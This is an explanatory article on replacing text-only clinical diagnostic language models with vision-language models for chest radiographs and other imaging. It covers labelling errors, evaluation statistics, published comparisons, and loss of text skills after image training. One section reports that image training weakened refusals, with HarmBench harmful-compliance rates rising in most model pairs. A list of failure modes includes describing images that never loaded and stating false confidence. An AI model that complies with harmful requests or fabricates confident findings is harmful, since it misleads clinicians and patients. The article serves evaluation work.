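# Vision-language models in clinical imaging: what happens to reliability and safety when a text-only diagnostic system is made to read images

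## What changes when a diagnostic system moves from text to images

A text-only clinical diagnostic system built around a language model receives a patient's history, laboratory values and a radiologist's written account of any images. It answers with a diagnosis, a ranked list of possibilities or a suggested next step. The language model, which does the reasoning and writes the answer, is the system's backbone. Developers now replace text-only backbones with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text and still answer in text. A system with a VLM backbone can work directly from the image, without a radiologist's account.

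Much of the research on this change concerns chest X-rays. They are the most common medical imaging study in the world, according to *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), which describes a large public collection of them. Doctors use them to look for heart and lung disease and to check that pacemakers, lines and tubes are in the right place. An examination usually consists of a frontal and a side view. Emergency and intensive care doctors often interpret the images before a radiologist does, which is one reason hospitals want software that can help.

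### Three designs and one invented patient

A diagnostic system built on a language model can use a radiograph in three ways. In the report-based design, a radiologist writes a report on the image, and the language model reads the report. In the classifier-based design, a separate image program checks for a fixed set of findings, which are named observations such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and passes its results to the language model as text. In the direct design, a vision-language model (VLM) receives the image along with the rest of the case.

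In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman with known heart failure arrives breathless, with swollen ankles, a temperature of 38.1 °C and a slightly raised white cell count. Her radiograph shows an enlarged heart and a small pleural effusion on the right. It shows no consolidation, the dense patch of airless lung that often indicates pneumonia. Her doctor asks the system for the most likely cause of the breathlessness.

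In the report-based design, a radiologist notes the enlarged heart in the body of the report and ends with a short summary that lists a small right pleural effusion and no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia. The language model uses the report and the patient's history to answer that her heart failure has probably worsened and that the fever needs a separate explanation. If it had answered pneumonia, the doctor could have caught the mistake in seconds by looking at the report.

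With the classifier-based design, the image program produces a line of scores: enlarged heart 0.88, pleural effusion 0.79, consolidation 0.35, pneumothorax (air around the lung) 0.02. The language model again ranks heart failure first but keeps pneumonia as a possibility. The scores omit the side and size of the effusion and cover only the findings on the program's fixed list. However, the doctor can check the radiograph for the consolidation scored at 0.35 and, if it isn't there, delete that entry before the language model starts. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an image program of this kind that gives a probability for each of 14 observations. It outperformed all three comparison radiologists on enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pleural effusion.

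With the direct design, the VLM receives the radiograph and the history, then outputs a diagnosis of right-sided pneumonia with a small effusion and a recommendation to start antibiotics. The diagnosis is wrong, although the answer is fluent and specific. The model may have mistaken the effusion for a consolidation, or it may have inferred pneumonia from the fever and the white cell count without using the image. Either error would produce the same paragraph, so the doctor cannot tell from reading it which one occurred.

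Moving to a VLM removes the written list of findings that existed before the reasoning started and that a person could check against the image. Developers can instruct a VLM to write out its findings first, but the same model then writes the diagnosis with the image and history still available, so the diagnosis need not follow from the list. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, write more generally that model-generated explanations "do not by themselves demonstrate causal or faithful model reasoning". A developer who stops the VLM after the list, has a person correct it and sends only the corrected text onward has in effect rebuilt the classifier-based design, with a VLM as the classifier.

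### How a language model comes to accept images

A VLM contains no such list because of how developers build it. The usual method goes back to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA, a general-purpose model assembled from existing parts.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long row of numbers. To accept a picture it needs the picture in the same form. A vision encoder does the first half of the conversion. This is a separate neural network, already trained on images and their captions, that divides a picture into small squares and outputs a row of numbers for each. Those rows do not yet match the format of the language model's own. A second component, the projector, converts them. In LLaVA the projector is a single matrix *W*, and the whole step is one multiplication:

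*H* = *W* · *Z*

Here *Z* is the encoder's output and *H* is a set of image tokens, each a row as long as the row for a word. The backbone then receives the image and word tokens in one sequence and generates its answer one token at a time.

The number of image tokens is modest. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open medical VLM, reports 21,760 tokens for 85 slices of a scan, or 256 for each image of 896 by 896 pixels. That averages one token for every square of 56 by 56 pixels. These tokens are not words, so nobody can inspect the sequence between the encoder and the backbone and read a finding such as "effusion, right, small".

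At this point the projector is untrained, so the backbone cannot use its output. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the vision encoder and the backbone (left their internal numbers, or weights, unchanged) and adjusted only the projector, using about 595,000 pairs of images and captions, until the backbone could reproduce the captions. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen but retrained the backbone along with the projector on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images, with suitable answers. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples. It received each image as captions and a list of objects with coordinates, much as the backbone does in the classifier-based design, and the researchers had it write in the tone of an assistant looking at the picture.

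In both stages the training objective is the same. For an answer of *L* tokens, it is to raise

*p*(answer | image, instruction) = ∏ *p*(*x*ᵢ | image, instruction, *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁), with *i* running from 1 to *L*,

which is the probability the model gives to each correct token in turn, given the image, the instruction and the answer so far. The image appears in the formula, but the formula does not force the model to use it. Where the question and the preceding words already make the right token likely, a model can do well in training without drawing on the image at all. Radiology reports are full of stock phrases, so this is a real concern for clinical models.

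Developers of medical VLMs vary the training procedure. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google built the first MedGemma from Gemma 3, a general model that already accepted images. The developers first retrained the vision encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs so that it would detect subtle, medically important differences. This changed the encoder's output, so they then had to readapt the language model to it. Finally, they combined distillation, in which the model learns from a larger model's answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own answers. For version 1.5, they froze the encoder and trained only the language model further.

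Anyone replacing a backbone should find out which parts the developer retrained. A backbone that stayed frozen throughout handles a case without an image exactly as it did before, because its weights haven't changed. Retraining the backbone removes that guarantee, and *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) found that it tends to weaken reasoning and instruction following.

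*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines natively multimodal models as those trained from scratch on all types of input at once, rather than built from a pretrained language model and a pretrained vision encoder. Some use early fusion, which needs no vision encoder. A linear layer turns squares of the image into tokens, and a single network processes them together with the text. Late-fusion models process the image in a separate encoder before combining it with the text. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to compare the two approaches and found that they performed about equally for the same amount of computation, with early fusion slightly ahead at small model sizes.

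Developers and researchers use the word "native" loosely, however. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, count Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as native because its image features feed into a jointly trained backbone. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists the same model among those assembled from pretrained parts. It matters more to a hospital whether a text-only version of the backbone exists. If it does, testers can compare the two and attribute any change to the image training. A model that learned images and text together from the start has no text-only version, so testers can compare it only with the old system as a whole.

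It is hard to say whether native training would help with radiographs. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* reports that bringing images in early prevents "vision laziness" and leads to stronger visual learning. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares ways of adding vision to a finished language model and reports that a ready-made encoder did worse than one trained from scratch alongside the language model, mostly on charts, text within pictures and questions that depend heavily on the image. The paper suggests that ready-made encoders miss fine detail. A faint shadow on a lung is also fine detail, but these results come from general images and may not carry over to radiographs.

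### Where the radiographs and their labels come from

Two public collections supply much of the data used to train and test these systems. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Each examination comes with the report a radiologist wrote at the time. CheXpert holds 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. *CXR-LLaVA*, a VLM for chest radiographs, was developed using 217,699 images with MIMIC-CXR reports and another 374,881 with labels, many of them from CheXpert.

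A label marks a finding as present or absent. A program extracts report-derived labels from the written reports, without anyone looking again at the hundreds of thousands of images. Irvin and colleagues wrote the program that labelled CheXpert, and the same program labelled MIMIC-CXR. It applies rules in three steps. First, it searches the report's closing summary, the "impression", for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as negative, uncertain or positive, defaulting to positive if no rule for negation or uncertainty matches. Finally, it combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations: positive, uncertain, negative, or blank if the impression never mentions the finding.

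The invented patient's report shows two ways this labelling can go wrong. Her radiologist mentioned the enlarged heart in the body of the report but not in the impression, so the label for an enlarged heart is left blank, and many researchers count a blank as a negative. The impression also says "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which a person reads as denying both. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a real MIMIC-CXR report with that wording which the program labelled as pneumonia, probably because its negation rules applied the "no" to "consolidation" but not to "pneumonia".

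To see how common such errors are, Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists check the labels on 120 images from each collection. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, they agreed with only 35% and 15%. The sample held 20 images for each of six labels, which overrepresented the rare and difficult ones, so these figures don't give error rates for the whole collections. The two radiologists also differed from each other on about a fifth of the images. But in 64 of the 70 CheXpert cases where at least one of them rejected the label, the original report supported the radiologist, which suggests that most of these errors arose when the labels were extracted from the reports.

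Better tools for extracting labels from radiology reports are now available. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 24,434 reports from a public collection of chest CT scans. The model's labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time, and a radiologist who reviewed 97 of the mismatches found GPT-5.4 right in 72.

A second problem would remain even with perfect extraction, because a report does not fully describe an image. For the 500 examinations in CheXpert's test set, *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared the labels a radiologist gave after reading only the impression with the majority verdict of five radiologists who looked only at the images. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain labels were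 treated. Some of the disagreement arose because radiologists labelling reports, unlike those labelling images, were told to leave a general finding blank when a more specific one applied. The rest has more to do with how radiologists work. In 101 cases the image showed an enlarged heart that the impression did not mention, often because intensive care patients have repeated radiographs and an unchanged large heart is not worth reporting each time. In 65 cases the impression mentioned a pleural effusion that the five radiologists did not find on the image. The reporting radiologist had earlier images for comparison and could write "decreased" or "trace residual" about an effusion that was now barely visible.

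This affects a VLM's training as well as its testing. A model trained on single images paired with reports that describe changes over time learns to write about changes that the image cannot show. The developers of MedGemma 1.5 removed mentions of such changes from chest radiograph reports during pretraining.

The choice of labels can also outweigh differences between models. MedGemma 1.5 has an F1 score of 89.5 on one MIMIC-CXR test set and 41.5 on another, each covering five findings. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. For the first set, radiologists had settled the labels, and the testers left out missing and uncertain ones. The second set used the original labels, which were derived from reports, and counted missing and uncertain ones as negative. The images also differ, so the labels may not explain the whole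 gap.

### Scoring the answers

Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common the finding is in the test set. Two simpler measures avoid this: sensitivity, the share of patients with the finding whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two.

Suppose a test set has 200 radiographs, 20 of them with a pleural effusion. A system flags 16 of the 20, for a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 153 of the other 180, for a specificity of 85%. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%. The table compares it with two systems that ignore the image and give the same answer every time.

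| Invented system | Plain accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the image | 84.5% | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Always answers "no effusion" | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "effusion" | 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

By plain accuracy the system that always answers "no effusion" wins. Balanced accuracy puts both constant systems at 50%, where they belong.

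Real systems can come close to that floor. Rafferty and Rajan trained image classifiers on one hospital's radiographs and tested them on another's without changing the decision thresholds. A classifier trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, averaged 99.7% sensitivity and 0.5% specificity across six labels on CheXpert. It gave a positive result for nearly everything, so its balanced accuracy was 50.1%, a failure that the sensitivity alone would have hidden.

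### How the new system can fail

How to fix a diagnostic error depends on its cause, which a balanced accuracy of 82.5% does not identify. The invented patient can illustrate six kinds of failure.

- The VLM can misread the image, by reporting a consolidation that is not there (a fabrication) or by missing the effusion that is (an omission).
- It can ignore the image and arrive at pneumonia from her fever and white cell count alone.
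- It can invent an image, describing her lungs in detail when the file never loaded (a mirage).
- It can be misled by text, repeating a mistaken "known pneumonia" from the referral note although her radiograph shows none.
- It can lose text skills during image training, and so handle her history and laboratory values worse than the old backbone did.
- It can state false confidence, giving 95% certainty to diagnoses that turn out right six times in ten.

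## Running the same cases as text and as images

The most direct test of a new backbone is to run each case twice, once with the imaging findings in writing and once with the images, and compare the answers. For the invented patient, the system would receive her radiologist's report in one run and her radiograph in the other, with all her other information unchanged. If its answer changed from heart failure to pneumonia, the change of input would probably be the cause, but not certainly, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

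### Counting the answers that change

Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, ran 139 questions from Japan's board examination for diagnostic radiologists. The text-only model received the wording of each question and its five options. The vision version received the same wording plus the images. The text-only model answered 57 questions correctly (41%) and the vision version 62 (45%). The paired results look like this:

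| | Right with images | Wrong with images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from text alone | 46 | 11 | 57 |
| Wrong from text alone | 16 | 66 | 82 |
| Total | 62 | 77 | 139 |

McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results, ignores the 112 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong. It uses only the 27 on which they differed. If the images made no difference, each of those 27 would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 is then

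*P* = 2 × [C(27,0) + C(27,1) + … + C(27,11)] / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.44,

where C(27,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* questions out of 27. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when *P* is below 0.05, so this one is not.

The two versions may still differ in accuracy, since an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 11. To rule out a loss of more than 2 points, a hospital would need roughly 1,900 questions, assuming that the versions performed equally well and disagreed as often as they did here.

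The net gain of five questions is also the result of 27 changes, 11 of them losses. In a clinical system, someone should read those losses one by one, because a missed pneumothorax matters more than a corrected minor finding. Someone should also read the explanations. Two radiologists gave the vision version's explanations a median score of 3 out of 5, against 5 and 4 for the text-only model's, and noted basic errors such as placing a lesion on the wrong side. They knew which model had written each answer, and they judged the text-only model by what it could have known without the images, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

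Many researchers use an ordinary chi-square test instead, which treats the two runs as if they came from separate groups of patients. This ignores the pairing and usually makes a real difference harder to detect. McNemar's test doesn't suit graded scores. For those, a tester can use a paired bootstrap, which redraws the cases at random many times, keeping each case's two results together, and records how much the difference varies. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology cases, uses this method to compare models' judgments with and without the images.

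### Early results depended on what the text contained

The text-only model in the Japanese test was given no description of the images. Other researchers gave their text-only models a full description and got very different results. All of these studies used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the differences in design still matter.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, tested ChatGPT on 106 quiz cases from the journal *Skeletal Radiology*. Given the patient's history and a written description of the imaging findings, ChatGPT diagnosed 43% of cases correctly. Given the history and the images themselves, the vision version diagnosed 8% correctly. The researchers used a chi-square test, but with 46 correct answers against 9, a paired test would have led to the same conclusion.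 The images could support a diagnosis, since two radiologists who worked from them scored 41% and 53%.

*Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases* (Mikhail, Milad and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of input on 422 eye cases. GPT-4 diagnosed 47.9% correctly from the case text with written descriptions of the figures, 38.4% from the case text with the figures themselves, and 49.3% from the case text with both figures and descriptions. Adding the figures to the descriptions therefore made a difference of only 1.4 percentage points. But the text-only result came from the group's earlier study, so the model may have changed in between.

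The vision version of a model did better than the text-only version in a study of 207 cases from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Busch, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Text and Image Analysis*, gave the text-only version just the patient's history. Adding the images raised correct diagnoses from 18% to 27% and correct multiple-choice answers from 47% to 64%. Some of the gain may have come from the prompt, because the researchers guided only the vision version through step-by-step reasoning.

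Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Diagnostic Accuracy*, instead used full case descriptions, including the results of investigations, from 363 published case reports, and compared the model's diagnoses with and without the reports' figures and tables. The model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 55.9% of cases without the images and 44.4% with them. It included the correct diagnosis in its top ten about equally often, at 87.9% and 85.1%. The prompts again differed, and the researchers ran the vision version about four months later.

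The RSNA, ophthalmology and case-report results fit a pattern in which images help when the text leaves out the findings but not when it includes them. The Japanese examination fits it less well, since its text left out the findings and the images still brought no significant gain. Sometimes the history alone is enough. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a test by Cunnington and colleagues on neurology quizzes, in which the best model scored 76.8% both with and without the scans.

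### A hospital study and its accidental experiment

Quiz cases and case reports are tidier than hospital records. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in their VALID study, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten models on inpatient cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received clinical notes, vital signs and laboratory results as text, and scans and radiology reports as images. Panels of two specialists settled the diagnosis for 300 cases. Three language models then compared each answer with the panel's and scored it from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety.

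VALID includes an unplanned comparison between unreadable and readable radiology reports. The researchers found that they had sent every report at 128 by 128 pixels, too small for a person to read, so they reran the cases with reports 512 pixels wide. Both runs included the scans, so the comparison measures how much the report text contributed. Readable reports raised the combined score by about 6% on average. Among the seven models in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, from 2.90 to 3.28. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 0.09, and Claude 4.1 Opus gained nothing.

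So most models did better with a radiologist's report, even though they had the images. The 6% figure is less likely to hold at another hospital. A model can invent the contents of an unreadable page, which may do more harm than having no page and would exaggerate the value of the report. The specialists on the panels also read the reports, so a model given the same report would be more likely to agree with them. But the clinical notes may already have mentioned some scan results, which would make the report look less useful than it is.

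The researchers also did not run the cases without the scans, so the 6% does not measure what the images contributed. The images may have added little once the reports were legible. In *ModaLens* (2026), replacing a chest radiograph with one from another examination changed 20.94% of MedGemma-27B's answers without the report, but only 4.26% with it.

All ten models also scored higher than the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses. The ward notes did not record reasoning, so this comparison used a version of the score that omits it. The doctors averaged 2.50 and the models between 2.87 and 3.35. The researchers had picked 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed, but the models also scored higher on the other 139, which were largely a random sample. The ward doctors worked under time pressure and rarely wrote out a structured list of alternatives, which counted for a fifth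 of the score. The models in this comparison also had the radiology reports, so their lead is no evidence that a hospital can do without those reports.

VALID also exposed a practical problem with the number of images per case. The median case had 91 images and the largest had 1,272, because each CT or MRI scan consists of many slices. In October 2025, the two Claude models accepted at most 100 images per request, and they returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases. OpenAI's models answered about 96% and Google's more than 99%. Bassett and colleagues scored each model only on the cases it answered. The scores hardly changed when they restricted the comparison to the 195 cases that every model had answered, so the missing answers did not distort the ranking much.

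A system that gives no answer for a third of a hospital's patients, mostly those with the most scans, has failed those patients, however well it scores on the rest. A paired comparison that drops unanswered cases removes cases where the image version failed. Testers should count these cases as wrong, or at least report them separately. A report-based system rarely reaches this limit, because a written report stays short however many slices it describes.

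### When an image makes the answer worse

The results on case reports suggested that an unneeded image can do harm, but the prompt had also changed, so the image may not have been the cause. Müller-Franzes, Jutz and colleagues (2025) made a clearer comparison in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks*. They asked five open models whether newborns needed treatment for jaundice. Each model received a photograph of the baby's skin, the blood level of bilirubin (the yellow pigment that causes jaundice), or both.

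In this dataset, a bilirubin threshold of 12.9 mg/dL perfectly separates the babies who needed treatment from those who did not, so a photograph could not improve on it. Qwen2.5 was right almost 100% of the time from the bilirubin value alone and 58.3% of the time from the photograph alone. Adding the photograph to the bilirubin value made Qwen2.5, Llama3.2 and Gemma3 less accurate than they were with the value alone.

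The result is narrow because the models were fairly small and general-purpose, the images were skin photographs, and few real diagnoses depend on one number. But the method transfers well to other settings. A developer can collect local cases in which a laboratory value determines the diagnosis, run them with and without an image, and count how many correct answers become wrong when the image is added. The image cannot supply information that the number lacks, so any loss of accuracy is interference.

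### Tests published in 2026

More recent studies mostly find that models diagnose better when images are added to the history. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, on 720 cases. Half the cases came from a teaching collection and half from routine work at a Chinese hospital. Radiologists chose the most informative images for each case. All ten models scored higher with the history and these images than with the history alone, with gains of 20% to 139%. The large percentages partly reflect low starting scores. On a scale from 0 to 3, no model averaged as much as 1.5 on either half of the cases.

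Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, tested models on 625 published cases, using different combinations of medical records, images and short captions. The captions gave details such as scan type and body part, with the diagnostic interpretation removed. Models did best with all three inputs. They did worse with captions from other patients' images than with no captions. A hospital could unknowingly give a model a mislabelled scan from its archive, so a test set should include some mislabelled images.

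In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 720 cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's collection of teaching cases. For each case, the models chose among five diagnoses using the patient's history and an average of eight images. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 57.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 55.3% and GPT-5.2 54.9%.

The researchers then gave four other models, including GPT-5, the same history and images plus an expert's summary of the imaging. Accuracy rose by 41.5 to 50.5 percentage points, with GPT-5 going from about 46% to about 88%. When the models instead relied on summaries they had written themselves, all four did worse than with no summary, GPT-5 by at least 7 points. This result is discouraging for having a VLM write out its findings before making a diagnosis.

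### The expert inside the written findings

A rise of more than 40 points from a paragraph of text illustrates the main difficulty with all these comparisons. Written findings already contain the perception of an expert who has searched the image, found the abnormality, decided that it matters and named it. Comparing a report-based system with a VLM therefore means comparing a model that has a radiologist's help with one that doesn't. For example, the invented patient's report gives the report-based system the most important negative finding in the case, that there is no focal consolidation, but the VLM has to establish this from the radiograph.

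Yao and colleagues conclude that the models reason well enough once the evidence is in words, but have trouble extracting it from the images. The drop with self-written summaries supports this. The size of the rise with published descriptions is less informative, because those descriptions can contain more than a reader could get from the images. People who write up a teaching case usually know the diagnosis, which affects what details they mention and how they describe them. Two clinicians who saw only the history and images answered 77% of a sample of 96 cases correctly, fewer than GPT-5 did with the expert summary. Yao and colleagues had also removed cases that text-only models could solve from the history, so the imaging evidence matters more in this set than it would among ordinary patients.

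The musculoskeletal study has the same weakness. Horiuchi and colleagues took the written findings from the "Answer" section of each quiz. They removed the biopsy results, diagnosis and discussion, but the remaining description still came from authors who knew the answer. Hindsight therefore accounts for an unknown part of the gap between 43% and 8%.

The image version of a case can also include an expert's work, because a radiologist may have chosen the images. For each hospital case, Wu and colleagues tested models on the radiologists' chosen images and on the full CT or MRI scan, supplied as a video or a stack of frames. At the full frame rate, all eight models that could process the scans did worse than with the chosen images, by 5% to 31%. Picking the right slice out of hundreds is a large part of reading a scan, and a benchmark built on key images doesn't test it. This is less of a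 problem for chest radiographs, because the system can take both views.

To avoid hindsight, the test should use reports that radiologists wrote before anyone had confirmed the diagnosis, with their omissions and mistakes left in. Jain and colleagues found that routine reports in CheXpert often don't mention an enlarged heart if it is unchanged. A report-based system has to cope with such gaps in daily use, so a fair test should include them.

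### Matching the comparison to the decision

When the text cases are routine reports, the expert's contribution to them is a flaw in the test unless the hospital is deciding whether to give up that contribution, which depends on what the VLM would replace.

| Decision | Inputs to compare | Studies with a similar design |
|---|---|---|
| Send the image instead of the radiologist's report | History and report, against history and image | Horiuchi and colleagues; Mikhail and colleagues |
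| Use the system before a radiologist has read the image | History alone, against history and image | Hirano and colleagues; Busch and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Keep the report and add the image | History and report, against history, report and image | Hirosawa and colleagues; Mikhail and colleagues |
| Replace an image classifier with a VLM | History and classifier scores, against history and image | None of the studies above |

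For the first decision, the evidence is unfavourable, but it is old and hindsight exaggerates it. VALID adds more recent support for keeping the report, since most models did worse without it. For the second, images usually helped, although from a low baseline. An emergency department at night may have no report for hours, so even a modest gain over the history alone could be worthwhile if the errors are tolerable. The third decision has the weakest support so far. In both studies with that design, images added little or made results worse when the text already contained the findings.

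The gap in the last row matters because the practical choice for chest radiographs is often between a VLM and a classifier that passes its scores to a language model. Neither uses a radiologist's reading of the image, so a test comparing them would avoid the expert-description problem.

Even a well-matched comparison does not show why a VLM scored well or badly. A VLM that does well with images may have relied on the wording of the questions. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of questions correctly. A VLM that does badly may have misread the images, or it may reason less well than the old backbone did. The musculoskeletal and Japanese studies cannot separate these two explanations, because the researchers changed the model and the input together. Testers can separate them by also running the new VLM on the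 old written reports, without images. If it matches the old backbone on the reports and falls behind only on the images, the problem is how it reads images.

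## Checking text skills and refusals after image training

A VLM that replaces a text-only backbone still has to process a lot of text, such as the invented patient's history and laboratory values. If image training has weakened the model's text skills, the system gets worse even for patients who never have a scan, and a test with only image questions won't detect it.

### Why image training changes answers to text

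A backbone uses the same weights for images and text, so retraining it on questions about images also changes how it handles text. Unless the training also includes text-only examples, the model may get worse at tasks it could do before, such as interpreting a page of laboratory results.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether image skills sit in one part of the network. They switched off the attention heads (small units that pass information between tokens) in Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM from Alibaba, one at a time while it answered questions about images. Switching off any one head lowered the score substantially. Image skills therefore seem to be spread through the whole backbone, with no separate image part that could be retrained on its own.

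The training material seems to matter more than how far the weights move. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision both come from the language model Qwen2-7B, but Qwen2-VL-7B was trained on more than 1.4 trillion tokens of multimodal data and LLaVA-OneVision on 8.5 million image examples. The weights of Qwen2-VL-7B moved about ten times as far from the original, yet LLaVA-OneVision lost much more on text. Its mathematics score fell from 60.0 to 14.6 and its coding score from 54.2 to zero. The zero suggests that LLaVA-OneVision no longer wrote code in a usable form, perhaps because its training had taught it to answer in another style.

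Image training can weaken refusals for the same reason. Developers usually teach a language model to decline harmful requests late in its training, and retraining it on images can partly overwrite this behavior.

Freezing the backbone prevents these changes for cases without an image, but it can reduce accuracy on images, since only the encoder and projector can adapt. NextGPT, which has a frozen backbone, answered 66.7% of questions correctly on a standard test about photographs. LLaVA-Next, from a family of models whose backbones are retrained, answered 81.8% after training on less than a third as many image examples. NextGPT also handles video and audio, so freezing may not explain the whole gap. A model with a frozen backbone may still behave differently when an image is present, because its original refusal training did not include image tokens.

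### Language models compared with their image-trained versions

Zhu and colleagues ran text-only tests on several language models and on the VLMs built from them. The table shows two sizes of the same model family.

| Text-only test | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 58.2 | 48.6 | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 49.8 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
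| Coding, first attempt | 54.2 | 37.6 | 72.5 | 47.7 |
| Broad knowledge | 35.1 | 40.0 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| Harmful compliance (lower is better) | 15.9 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 11.2 |

The instruction-following test, IFEval, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a set format. The mathematics test has 5,000 problems, each with a definite final answer. In the coding test, the model writes short programs, which count as correct if they pass a set of checks. The knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Harmful compliance is the share of attempts to get harmful help that succeed, measured on HarmBench, a set of 200 requests.

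Instruction following probably matters most for a diagnostic system. Its prompt may require five diagnoses, most likely first, with no drug doses, and other software may have to read the answer. If the backbone no longer follows that format after image training, the system can fail even when the medical content is correct.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models lose less reasoning ability, perhaps because they have spare capacity to absorb the new training. The mathematics results fit this, as the large model lost 5.3 points and the small one lost 10.2. But the large model lost about twice as much as the small one on instruction following, and also lost more on first-attempt coding, so larger models still need their text skills tested after image training.

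Harmful compliance rose in four of the five pairs in which the new model had been trained on images or video. In LLaVA-1.5 it rose from 24.6% to 44.4%. In Qwen2-VL-7B it fell by 4.5 points, but that is only nine requests in 200 and could be due to chance.

These pairs can't show that image training alone caused the losses, because developers often change the text data and instruction training at the same time. A proper control would be the same language model retrained for as long on text only. A hospital choosing between two finished models can accept this uncertainty, since whichever model it picks comes with the effects of all its training.

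The newest pair in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, did worse on all four text tests after training on images, audio and video. The mathematics score fell from 75.5 to 71.5 and the broad knowledge score from 56.3 to 47.0, so the knowledge gain in the older pairs was not reliable. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how much text skill, if any, a model family released in 2026 loses. A buyer should ask the developer for the same comparison on the current model, or run it themselves.

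### The two versions of MedGemma 27B

Google released its medical model MedGemma 27B in text-only and multimodal versions, a rare pairing among medical models. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives both versions' scores on text-only medical questions and calls the multimodal results preliminary. The last column below gives an approximate 95% interval for the difference, treating the two runs as separate groups because the report has no question-by-question results. A paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals.

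| Test | Questions | Text-only | Multimodal | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam style) | 1,273 | 87.7 | 85.3 | −2.4 | −5.1 to +0.3 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 4,183 | 74.2 | 70.2 | −4.0 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 3,685 | 87.0 | 86.2 | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | 2,450 | 25.7 | 23.7 | −2.0 | −4.4 to +0.4 |
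| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 500 | 76.8 | 77.2 | +0.4 | −4.8 to +5.6 |
| AfriMed-QA (African medical questions) | 25 | 84.0 | 72.0 | −12.0 | −35 to +11 |

The largest drop, on AfriMed-QA, is the weakest evidence because it is a fall from only 21 correct answers to 18. The 4.0-point drop on MedMCQA was measured on more than 4,000 questions and is the only one that chance cannot easily explain.

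Even that drop may not come entirely from image training. Elsewhere in the report, the same text-only scores are marked "with test-time scaling", meaning the model used extra computation on each answer, but the multimodal scores are not. If the multimodal version ran without it, that accounts for some of the gap.

The multimodal version scored 90.5% on text questions about patients' electronic records, against 86.3% for the text-only version. Its developers had added training data of exactly this kind to the multimodal version.

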